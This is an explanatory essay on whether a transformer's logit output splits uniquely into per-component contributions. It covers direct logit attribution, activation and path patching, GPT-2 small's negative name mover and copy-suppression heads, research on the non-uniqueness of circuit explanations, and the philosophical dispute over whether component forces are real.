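# Whether a transformer's output divides uniquely into component contributions

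## How a transformer's output is written as a sum of contributions

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given some text, a transformer computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained networks, often write such a score as a sum with one term for each part of the network. Usually some terms are positive and others negative, so some parts appear to raise a word's score while others appear to lower it.

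The terms in the sum add up exactly to the score. Other sums over the same network are also exact, but they can give the same part a different amount or even a different sign. It is therefore an open question whether there is one correct way to divide a transformer's output among its parts, and whether two parts with opposite signs oppose each other in any sense beyond having opposite signs in the sum. Judging either question requires knowing how researchers build the sum and what else they measure.

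### From text to logits

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 has about 50,000 entries. The network first looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in the text, called the token's embedding. Each layer in a series then adds something to the vector at every position. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the residual stream does no processing of its own. At any point in the network, it is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

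Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives a weight to every position up to the current one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number to get the activations of the layer's neurons, and multiplies those activations by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that an MLP layer's output is itself a sum of one fixed vector per neuron, each scaled by that neuron's activation.

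A component is any part of the transformer that writes to the residual stream, whether an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron. Writing means adding a vector to the stream, and reading means taking the stream as input.

Standard code joins the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, and show that multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products gives the same vector. Analysts prefer the sum because it is easier to interpret.

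After the last layer two operations remain. The first is a normalization, which brings the final state of the stream to a standard size. The second is the unembedding, a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. The product of a token's column with the normalized final state is that token's logit, its raw score. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Writing z(X) for the logit of token X, it computes

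P(X) = exp(z(X)) / (sum of exp(z(t)) over every token t in the vocabulary).

### Why researchers compare two logits

If a component adds 5 to every logit, it multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by exp(5). This factor cancels, so the probabilities don't change. A logit on its own therefore has no natural zero, and a component can add a large positive amount to the logit of X without making X more likely.

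The difference between two logits does not have this defect, because a shift common to both drops out. It also has a plain meaning:

z(X) − z(Y) = log( P(X) / P(Y) ).

A logit difference of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as probable as another. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used this measure in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

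Using the logit difference also has practical advantages. In the Mary and John sentence, a component that raises all names equally has no effect on the difference, so an analyst can study the choice between names separately from the prediction that a name comes next. Dividing up probabilities would work badly. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They recommend the logit difference over other measures but warn that it can rise because Y's logit fell while X's stayed the same, so the two logits are worth checking separately too.

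When there are more than two possible answers, analysts subtract an average logit, and they have to decide which tokens to average over. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. Subtracting the mean logit of the whole vocabulary gives credit to components that only push down tokens other than the four letters, while subtracting the mean of the four letters gives them none. Lieberum and colleagues used the mean of the four letters because they wanted to know how the model picks the right one, but they say that a full investigation would need both.

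### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) scores a component by passing its output alone through the unembedding. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Expand the final state. Call the final state of the residual stream at the last position s. Then s = e + c1 + c2 + … + cn, where e is the embedding and each c is what one component wrote. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so with every MLP layer as a single component the sum has 157 terms.

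2. Fix the scale. The normalization divides s by a number σ that measures the size of s. Since σ depends on all the terms together, s/σ does not strictly break into separate pieces. DLA takes the value that σ actually had in the run under study and treats it as a constant, and division by a constant applies to each term separately. Some models also subtract the vector's mean and multiply by learned gains. Both operations are linear, and analysts fold them into the unembedding.

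3. Take the product with the readout direction. Let u be the unembedding column of X minus the unembedding column of Y. Then

z(X) − z(Y) = u·e/σ + u·c1/σ + u·c2/σ + … + u·cn/σ.

The direct logit attribution of component i is the term u·ci/σ. These terms, plus a few fixed terms in models with bias vectors, sum to the model's true logit difference because σ is the true scale. However, the method does not account for how σ would change if a component's output changed.

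The same steps can divide the output into smaller contributions. Ferrando and colleagues give one formula for a single neuron's contribution and another that splits a head's contribution by the position the information came from.

The idea behind DLA goes back to the logit lens. In 2020 nostalgebraist, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, applied GPT-2's unembedding to the residual stream at intermediate layers to see what the model would have predicted had it stopped there. Elhage and colleagues describe their 2021 framework as a similar observation, but they focus on the terms that add up to the stream. They argue that these terms are the things to study because the stream is only their sum, and that multiplying each one out shows how it affects the logits. They did this for attention-only models with at most two layers, leaving out normalization and biases for simplicity.

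By 2023 researchers had applied the method to models of ordinary commercial size. Lieberum and colleagues used it on Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 heads each, and found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) made up 80% of all the positive contributions to the correct letter. They excluded components with consistently negative contributions from the total, so the 80% figure does not show how much those components offset the positive ones.

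### An example with two components

As an example, take a very small model with a two-dimensional residual stream, two components that write to it, and no embedding term or normalization. The prompt contains an instruction that calls for token X, but training has made token Y the likely continuation. X might be "YES" after a request to answer in capitals, and Y the ordinary "Yes". The readout direction for X minus Y is u = (1, −1).

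| | Vector | Product with u |
|---|---|---|
| Component A writes | (3, 0) | +3 |
| Component B writes | (−1, 1) | −2 |
| Final state | (2, 1) | +1 |

The model's logit difference is +1 in favor of X. Direct logit attribution (DLA) splits this difference into +3 from A and −2 from B. These contributions are opposed, meaning that they have opposite signs within the same split.

The example also shows why the quantity being split has to be a difference between logits. Suppose the vocabulary has only X and Y, with unembedding columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then B lowers the logit of X by 1 and raises the logit of Y by 1. If we add the vector (1, 0) to both columns, giving (2, 0) and (1, 1), both logits go up by 2, the probabilities are identical, and u is still (1, −1). But B now lowers the logit of X by 2 and leaves the logit of Y unchanged. The model's behaviour therefore can't settle whether B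 "promotes Y", but B's contribution to the difference is −2 in both versions.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Direct logit attribution (DLA) follows a component's output only along the direct path through the residual stream to the unembedding. Later components also read from the residual stream, and their outputs may depend on what the earlier component wrote. A component can therefore change the transformer's output both directly and through later components.

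To define these effects one needs an alternative output with which to compare the actual one. Let a be what component A wrote, let a* be the alternative, and let R(a) be the sum of everything that later components write when A writes a. With the scale fixed:

- the direct effect of A is u·(a − a*)/σ, the change that A's own output makes at the unembedding;
- the indirect effect of A is u·(R(a) − R(a*))/σ, the change that A makes by altering what later components write;
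- the total effect of A is the two together, the whole change in the logit difference when A's output goes from a* to a and the rest of the network responds.

If a* is zero, the direct effect equals the DLA. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) gives a shorter version, which writes the logits as the unembedding applied to a + R(a) and calls the second term the indirect effect. This version is convenient but slightly imprecise, because R(a) also includes whatever the later layers would have written anyway. Subtracting R(a*) removes that part.

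In the example, DLA cannot distinguish between two different networks. In the first, B writes (−1, 1) whatever A writes, so A has an indirect effect of 0 and a total effect of +3, compared with A writing zero. In the second, B writes (−1, 1) only because A wrote (3, 0), and would write nothing if A wrote nothing. So A has a direct effect of +3, an indirect effect of −2 and a total effect of +1.

Lieberum and colleagues found gaps of this kind among their 45 components, whose total effects followed their direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for this, but suggested, without testing the idea, that later parts of the model might weaken logits that are too strong. One head in layer 24 had a total effect far larger than its direct effect, because it supplies information that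 later heads need to find the correct letter.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Ferrando and colleagues mention, is an alternative to DLA and the total effect. It is a family of methods that pass credit for the output back through the layers by fixed rules.

### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

DLA needs a single run of the model. Measuring a total effect requires an ablation, in which the researcher overwrites a component's output and lets the later layers recompute. The three common kinds of ablation differ in the replacement value.

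Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the average output as if it were a constant, and they report noisy results from this method. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. In their study of the Mary and John sentences, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names, so that the ablation removed the information about who was who but kept the grammar. Resampling ablation replaces the output with the component's output on another prompt.

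Activation patching is the general procedure for copying values between runs, and resampling ablation is a form of it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with factual recall:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. Everything downstream recomputes.
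4. Compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the unpatched run.
5. Repeat for each component of interest.

The change in step 4 is the component's total effect when its activation is replaced with its activation on the other prompt. This method doesn't detect the effects of components that respond to what the two prompts share. For example, components that detect that the text is English, or that a place name comes next, behave alike in both runs, so patching them changes little.

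The result of patching also depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda call it noising when the patch goes into a run that shows the behaviour, and denoising when it goes into a run that does not. If an output needs two components at once, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough on its own, the results are reversed. A full sweep takes a lot of compute for very large models, so researchers sometimes use attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

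Activation patching lets a change spread everywhere, so it does not separate direct from indirect effects. Path patching does, by letting the change reach only chosen components. Wang and colleagues introduced it with four forward passes, for a sending head and a receiver:

1. Run the model on a new prompt and save all activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save all activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt with the sending head set to its value from the new prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what the receiver would compute under these conditions.
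4. Run it on the original prompt once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, let the later layers recompute, and compare the logit difference with the original one.

If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the result is the sending head's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts and found that three heads strongly raised the logit difference and two lowered it.

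The third pass freezes the attention heads but recomputes the MLP layers, so a change that travels from the sending head through an MLP layer still counts as direct, though it would not in DLA. Lieberum and colleagues describe a stricter intervention, which replaces the sender's old output with the new one directly in the receiver's input. Two studies could therefore report different direct effects for the same head and both be correct.

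Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the procedure to any set of paths. Their device is to give each path its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to the stream. The output is f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x, in which x occurs four times, once for each path from input to output. Numbering the copies gives

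f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0.

Replacing x1 with another prompt changes only what f0 sends directly to the output, and replacing x3 changes only what f0 sends through f1.

In the small example, path patching distinguishes the two networks that DLA could not. In the network where B responds to A, we replace A's output with zero on one path at a time.

| A's output replaced with zero | Final state | Logit difference | Effect of A along that path |
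|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | (2, 1) | +1 | |
| on the path to the unembedding | (−1, 1) | −2 | +3 |
| on the path to B | (3, 0) | +3 | −2 |
| on both paths | (0, 0) | 0 | +1 |

In the network where B ignores A, the path to B would show an effect of 0. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend path patching to distinguish a component that affects the output through another component from one that affects it directly while the other component reads its signal and boosts or cancels it. Ordinary activation patching gives the same result in both cases.

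### Whether A and B are opposed

With contributions of +3 and −2, the plainest reading is that A works for the instruction and B works against it. The model's output does not force that reading on anyone. It fixes a logit difference of +1 and is silent on how to divide it. Whether A and B are really opposed turns on four choices:

1. The parts and directions. An analyst could count A and B as one unit, which contributes +1 and has nothing opposed to it, or cut the two along other lines.
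2. The baseline, meaning the alternative against which one measures a contribution. DLA compares B's output with zero. B's average output, or its output on a prompt without the instruction, may give another number.
3. The credit for indirect effects. If B writes (−1, 1) because A wrote (3, 0), the −2 can go on B's account, as in DLA, or on A's, as in A's total effect.
4. The handling of non-additive effects. Normalization and other non-linear steps make the effect of one component depend on what the others write, and a sum with one term per component has to put that joint part somewhere.

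## The case that opposed contributions are facts about the network

One reply is that the opposition between components A and B is a fact about the network, just as its weights are, and that none of these four choices changes it. A wrote (3, 0) and B wrote (−1, 1) before any analyst looked at the network, and the two vectors point opposite ways along the readout direction. On this view, an analyst who groups the parts differently or picks another baseline is describing something else.

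Interpretability researchers seldom state this view explicitly, since their papers are mostly about mechanisms. The argument below is reconstructed from how they describe transformers and what they have found about particular attention heads.

### The argument from architectural addition

On this view, a transformer's final state divides into contributions the way a shop's daily takings divide by customer. The till adds up what each customer paid. Similarly, each layer computes a vector and the program adds it to the residual stream, so writing the final state as a sum records steps that the computer carried out. A rectangle's area does not divide this way. If the rectangle is 3 by 4 metres, it makes no sense to ask how many of its 12 square metres are due to the length, because length and width multiply.

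The terms also come from separate calculations. Elhage and colleagues describe the heads in a layer as independent and running in parallel. Each head has its own weights, which determine how much it attends to each position and how it turns the information there into an output. That output doesn't depend on the outputs of the other heads in the same layer.

Standard code joins the heads' results into one vector and multiplies it by a single matrix, rather than computing each head's contribution separately and adding them up. That product is still a sum over the vector's entries, and each head fills its own block of entries, so grouping the entries by head follows a division that the designers built in. But the claim that the computer did the adding is exact only for whole layers, and for single heads it relies on their having separate weights.

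The argument needs evidence that training gave some components a regular tendency to lower the logit of a token that the rest of the network favours. It is not enough that components have separate weights and that their outputs are added together. Both are also true of a transformer with random weights, where about half of the contributions to any logit difference would be negative by chance, and nobody would call those components opponents.

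### Heads that lower the right name

The best-known evidence comes from the Mary and John sentences. Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification (IOI), because the right next word is the indirect object (Mary), not the subject (John), whose name appears twice. They generated the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, although it gives the right name an average probability of only 49%.

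Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, where a circuit is a subset of components that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Heads in later layers use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name. The name mover heads then copy the remaining name into the prediction.

The three main name movers are heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then by head, both counted from zero. On average they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through each head's output weights and the unembedding, and looked for the same name among the five highest logits. The name was among them more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with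 less than 20% for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues named negative name mover heads, share the name movers' attention pattern but write in the opposite direction. With the sign of their output weights reversed, they pass the copying test 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head. They lower the correct name's logit in a task that the model nearly always gets right.

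Wang and colleagues also removed the two heads from the circuit by mean ablation, with every head outside the circuit already ablated:

| Negative heads removed | Mean logit difference of the circuit |
|---|---|
| none | 3.10 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 |
| 11.10 | 3.13 |
| both | 4.07 |

Removing the two heads together increases the circuit's logit margin for the right name by almost 1. This effect is large and has the sign expected from their direct contributions. Removing either head alone has a much smaller effect, so the size of each head's opposition depends on whether the other is present.

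The pattern extends beyond names. Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once, so the model could predict the second half by copying the first. Most name movers raised the logit of the correct next token, while the negative heads lowered it. The researchers speculated that the negative heads help the model "hedge" against mistakes that would greatly increase its loss, but they did not test this.

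### Copy suppression

A year later McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, proposed an account of head 10.7 across ordinary text. They define copy suppression in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the token's logit.

Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love", and its output lowers the logit of "love", which allows the model to predict "war" instead. In a blog post on the same work, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that the model wrongly continues with "love" when this head is removed.

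McDougall and colleagues checked the account against the head's weights, without using any text. To test what the head writes, they computed how attending to a given token changes every logit. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". To test what the head attends to, they fed it the direction of one predicted token and compared its attention to every token in the vocabulary. In 95.7% of cases, it attended most to the predicted token.

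McDougall and colleagues then compared the head with a stripped-down version of it on real text. The stripped-down version acts only on the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that point, and it can only lower the logit of the token it attends to. They measured how far the model's predictions moved when they substituted this version and when they removed the head's direct effect altogether, using KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The substitution moved the predictions 23.1% as far as the removal did, so they say copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does.

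This percentage depends on the measure. It is 82% by the head's average effect on the model's loss, but 45% by the absolute change in loss at each token. Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% on the KL measure, although none scored as high as head 10.7. The head's attention is less fully explained than its output. When McDougall and colleagues computed the attention from the predicted tokens' directions alone, they recovered 25% of the head's effect, and 61% after they added related words and fitted a correction for each token. Some other part of the residual stream also guides the head, but they do not know what it represents.

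Copy suppression could explain the interaction in the table above. When 10.7 makes the model predict a token less strongly, 11.10 suppresses that token less. If 10.7 is removed, 11.10 suppresses the token more and makes up for part of the lost suppression.

### Why lowering a likely token can help

A component that lowers the favoured token's logit can improve the model. Training minimizes the loss, which at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the small example, A alone would produce a logit difference of +3, which gives X a probability of 95%. B lowers X's logit, reducing the difference to +1 and the probability to 73%. Suppose that in contexts like this one X comes next 75% of the time and Y otherwise. Adding B then reduces the average loss from 0.80 to 0.56.

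If X came next 95% of the time, the average loss would be 0.20 with A alone and 0.36 with both, so the same B would make the predictions worse. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 similarly hurts the prediction on almost as many tokens as it helps, although its average effect is beneficial. About half of the benefit comes from the 5% of tokens where the head matters most. In a sample of those tokens, 80% of the cases met their criteria for copy suppression.

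They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Head 10.7 stood out for reducing overconfidence, which most other heads increase.

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why training produces such heads, but do not claim to know the reason. The heads may form to reduce overconfidence, or to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, since most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text. Or they may offset a side effect of GPT-2's design: the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so it tends to predict the current token again. The last theory doesn't explain the weaker copy suppression they found in Pythia, a family of open models with two separate matrices. They also warn that a head's function in the finished model may differ from the one it first formed to serve.

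### What later work confirmed and revised

Both studies are early work on a model with 124 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards. Later researchers have found suppressing components in other models and tasks, but they have revised the account of what these components suppress.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, come closer than most to claiming that contributions really oppose each other. They describe recalling facts and copying from the prompt as competing mechanisms, and trace which one dominates the final prediction. Their prompts contain a false statement, for instance that Australia's official language is Indonesian, followed by the same sentence without its last word. On these prompts, heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small favour the true answer by lowering the score of the false one.

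*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced most of these results and tested whether the heads suppress only false statements in the prompt. The heads suppress true statements too, which supports general copy suppression. Their effect also varied with the subject matter, more so in Pythia-6.9B, the larger of the two models tested.

The same two heads therefore lower the score of the right answer in the Mary and John sentences and of the wrong answer in the Australia sentence. In both cases they lower the score of the token they attend to, whether or not it is correct. Someone who had seen only the IOI results might have described the heads as working against the task, but that description fails for the Australia sentence, where lowering the wrong answer's score favors the right one.

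*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides similar evidence from models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. It examines the head in each model whose ablation most weakened the preference for the right name over the repeated one. All three heads attend strongly to the repeated name and lower its score, which helps with the task, whereas GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the score of the right name. Early in training, the models copied the repeated name into their predictions, even though this already made the predictions worse. The heads began suppressing it later. This order fits the theory that suppressing heads form to correct naive copying, but doesn't prove it, and the theory was meant to explain heads that lower a different name.

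Suppressing earlier tokens is also useful when a model has to list several right answers to a question. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied models doing this and found that attention in the later layers lowers the logits of answers already given.

It is less clear that particular heads keep their roles from one training run to the next. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same size that Stanford researchers trained by one recipe from different random seeds. By the study's stricter threshold, the smallest set of heads sufficient for IOI had two or three members in the Stanford models and four in GPT-2 small. The search in GPT-2 small covered only a chosen pool of heads, which did not include the negative name movers, so the comparison doesn't show how often they arise. McDougall and colleagues had earlier found a head in one Stanford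 model that also wrote against the right name, but it attended equally to both names. This variation is consistent with the view that opposition is a fact about a given network, but it counts against treating the negative name movers as a standard part of language models.

### Regular roles and opposition between parts

There is good evidence that attention heads can play consistent roles. Head 10.7 lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, its weights predict this effect for most of the vocabulary, and ablation confirms that the effect reaches the output. A negative contribution from this head therefore reflects behavior the network learned in training.

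But a component can regularly lower a logit without acting against another component. In the small example, suppose we record contributions on three prompts where A writes different amounts, and compare two possible versions of B.

| A's contribution | B's contribution if it is fixed | B's contribution if it varies with A's |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | −2 | −2 |
| +1.5 | −2 | −1 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |

B never raises X in either version, so the sign of its contribution is stable. In the fixed version, B's output always favors Y and would lower X even if A did not exist. Where B's contribution varies with A's, B may be reading what A wrote, or both may be reading the same instruction in the prompt. Recording more ordinary prompts may never separate these two explanations, because both can produce the same numbers. The analyst has to change A's output and see whether B's changes too.

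In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer on Sudoku puzzles, in which no digit may occur twice in a row, column or box. They found heads that attend to one of these units, lower the logits of digits already present in it, and raise those of absent digits. This role is regular, but it doesn't require another component to have raised the forbidden digit's logit first. Because the same head raises some logits and lowers others, the sign of its contribution depends on the token as well as the head.

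*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes two heads with opposed contributions. Both attend to the same tokens, but one copies them and the other suppresses them. The heads operate in parallel, so neither can respond to the other during a run, although their roles may well have developed together in training. The paper concludes that the suppressing head plays a supporting role, slightly adjusting the copying head's effect, and notes that copy suppression is harder to explain here as the correction of an earlier head's error.

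GPT-2 small contains a pair like this. Head 10.7 cannot respond to name mover 10.0, whatever their signs, because they are in the same layer. It can respond to name movers 9.6 and 9.9, one layer earlier, and McDougall and colleagues showed that it does. When they replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, the negative heads lost almost all their preference for the right name. The gap between their attention to that name and to the first mention of the repeated name was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

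Wang and colleagues had already seen a sign of this dependence when they ablated the name movers. Other heads, which they call backup name movers, made up for much of the lost effect, and head 10.7's effect on the logit difference turned from negative to positive. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that seven of the ten IOI heads they could test act as counterweights, meaning that their contribution falls as an earlier component's signal rises.

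These interventions are good evidence that the negative heads of GPT-2 small act against its name movers. We could not conclude this just from the fact that the heads' outputs are added together, that the heads have separate weights, and that their contributions have a stable sign, because all three would also be true if the negative heads read the names straight from the prompt.

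## The case that opposed contributions are artifacts of the description

The experiments on GPT-2 small's negative heads show that those heads respond to the name movers, but not that a direct logit attribution (DLA) gives the correct figures for each component, such as +3 for A and −2 for B. On a second view of opposed contributions, there are no correct figures, because the network fixes only their total. A company that earns 1 million through two subsidiaries can report profits of 3 million and −2 million, or half a million each, depending on what one subsidiary charges the other for services. On this view, the signs in a DLA similarly depend on the convention used to divide the total.

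### Moving a vector from one term to another

In the small example A writes a = (3, 0), B writes b = (−1, 1), and the final state is (2, 1). Now pick any vector v, add it to A's term and subtract it from B's. The sum stays the same:

(a + v) + (b − v) = a + b.

With the readout direction u = (1, −1), A's contribution to the logit difference becomes 3 + u·v and B's becomes −2 − u·v.

| v | A's term | B's term | A's contribution | B's contribution | Total |
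|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (−1, 1) | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| (−2.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 1) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| (−4, 0) | (−1, 0) | (3, 1) | −1 | +2 | +1 |

All three rows are exact. The opposition disappears in the middle row, and in the last row A is the component with the negative contribution to X. Both contributions are positive only when u·v lies between −3 and −2, so almost every choice of v gives opposed contributions.

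Larger networks leave more freedom in how to divide the output. The sum for GPT-2 small has 157 terms, so an analyst could choose any values for 156 of the contributions and set the last one to make the total correct. Some of these alternative divisions can be produced by changing the network itself, for instance by moving a constant from one component's bias vector to another's.

The argument for the artifact view has four premises:

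1. The softmax receives only the total, so the model's output is the same however an analyst splits it.
2. Every total has endlessly many exact splits, and they disagree about which components are opposed.
3. Nothing else about the network makes one of these splits the correct one.
4. If no split is correct, opposition belongs to the description and not to the network.

Premises 1 and 2 are arithmetic. People who regard opposed contributions as facts about the network deny premise 3. They point out that A wrote (3, 0) during the run, not (−1, 0), so only the first row of the table matches the record of the run. People who regard opposition as a causal relation can accept premise 3 and deny premise 4. For them, A and B may oppose each other even if no split is correct, as long as changing one component to a stated alternative has a definite effect.

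Premise 3 is easier to defend for some pairs of components than for others. If A is in an early layer and B in a late one, the layers between them read a stream that contains A's vector but not B's. Adding v to what A writes would change the input to each of those layers, so A's vector matters to the computation separately from B's. But when two heads are in the same layer, such as GPT-2 small's heads 10.0 and 10.7, no component reads the stream after one has written and before the other has, so every later component receives only the sum of their outputs.

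### Whether a behaviour fixes its explanation

Exactness is a weak test, and someone who denies premise 3 may hope that a stricter one leaves a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined whether the stricter tests that interpretability researchers already use allow only one explanation of a given behaviour. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one set of parameters.

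They chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways:

- Starting from the network, they tried every circuit by deleting all the neurons and connections outside it. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that would match the activations of the neurons in each circuit, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.
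- Starting from an algorithm, meaning a particular combination of logic gates that yields XOR, they looked for neurons that could stand for its intermediate values. To pass, a set of neurons had to change the output just as the algorithm predicts when the researchers replaced its activations with those from another input. They tried two algorithms. Both passed, with 159 different placements in the network between them.

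As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, though it is unknown whether the earlier layers contain any circuit that could be joined to them.

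Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. For those who want a single explanation, they recommend stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also consider that a single explanation may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make the same predictions from different starting points. They acknowledge that language models are very different from their toy networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

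The experiments only partly support premise 3, because they concern circuits rather than additive contributions. If two people carry a table that either could have carried alone, several sets of people are sufficient for the job, but scales under their feet would still show how much weight each one bore. Similarly, a network can contain 85 sufficient circuits even though each neuron's activation is unambiguous. The results do show that many incompatible explanations can pass tests based on intervention, which are much stricter than exactness.

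*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extends the finding to language models. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and only the frequency of those tokens in the training data varied. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated searches at the same frequency. But connections found at one frequency also helped at the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that search algorithms pick one member from a class of interchangeable circuits. Their method can detect real differences, since it found two mechanisms in small transformers they trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue.

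Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of 12 neurons in three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. Replacing the 12 activations with those from a prompt that asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to switch the preference. This happened more often when the model had been unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

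Different circuits can also reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four common tasks and reports that a circuit found on one version of a task can perform poorly on another. Bayat Makou and colleagues had earlier changed only token frequency, and their circuits transferred well. Whether a circuit transfers is a fact about the network, so researchers can sometimes use transfer to tell whether two circuits describe the same mechanism or different ones. Other researchers now assume that explanations are not unique. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the result of Méloux and colleagues and measures the problems that non-uniqueness causes when someone files an explanation as evidence.

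### The dispute over component forces

Philosophers of physics have argued for more than forty years about a similar sum, and whether the component forces in it are real or only the resultant is. For example, when two particles have mass and like electric charges, gravity pulls them together and electrical repulsion pushes them apart. A physicist calculates the two forces and adds them as vectors to get the resultant, and the particles move apart.

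Nancy Cartwright argued in 1980, and again in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), that only the resultant force is real. People add the numbers that stand for forces, she wrote, but "Nature does not 'add' forces." She was arguing partly against John Stuart Mill, who held that when two forces act on a body, each has its full effect. Cartwright considered a body that stays still because it is pulled equally hard to the left and to the right. On Mill's account, the forces have moved it several feet each way.

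Lewis Creary (1981) held the opposite view, that the components are real and the resultant is a mathematical fiction. On his account, the law of gravity and Coulomb's law give the forces present, and Newton's second law gives the acceleration they produce together. Cartwright later granted that this view was plausible for forces.

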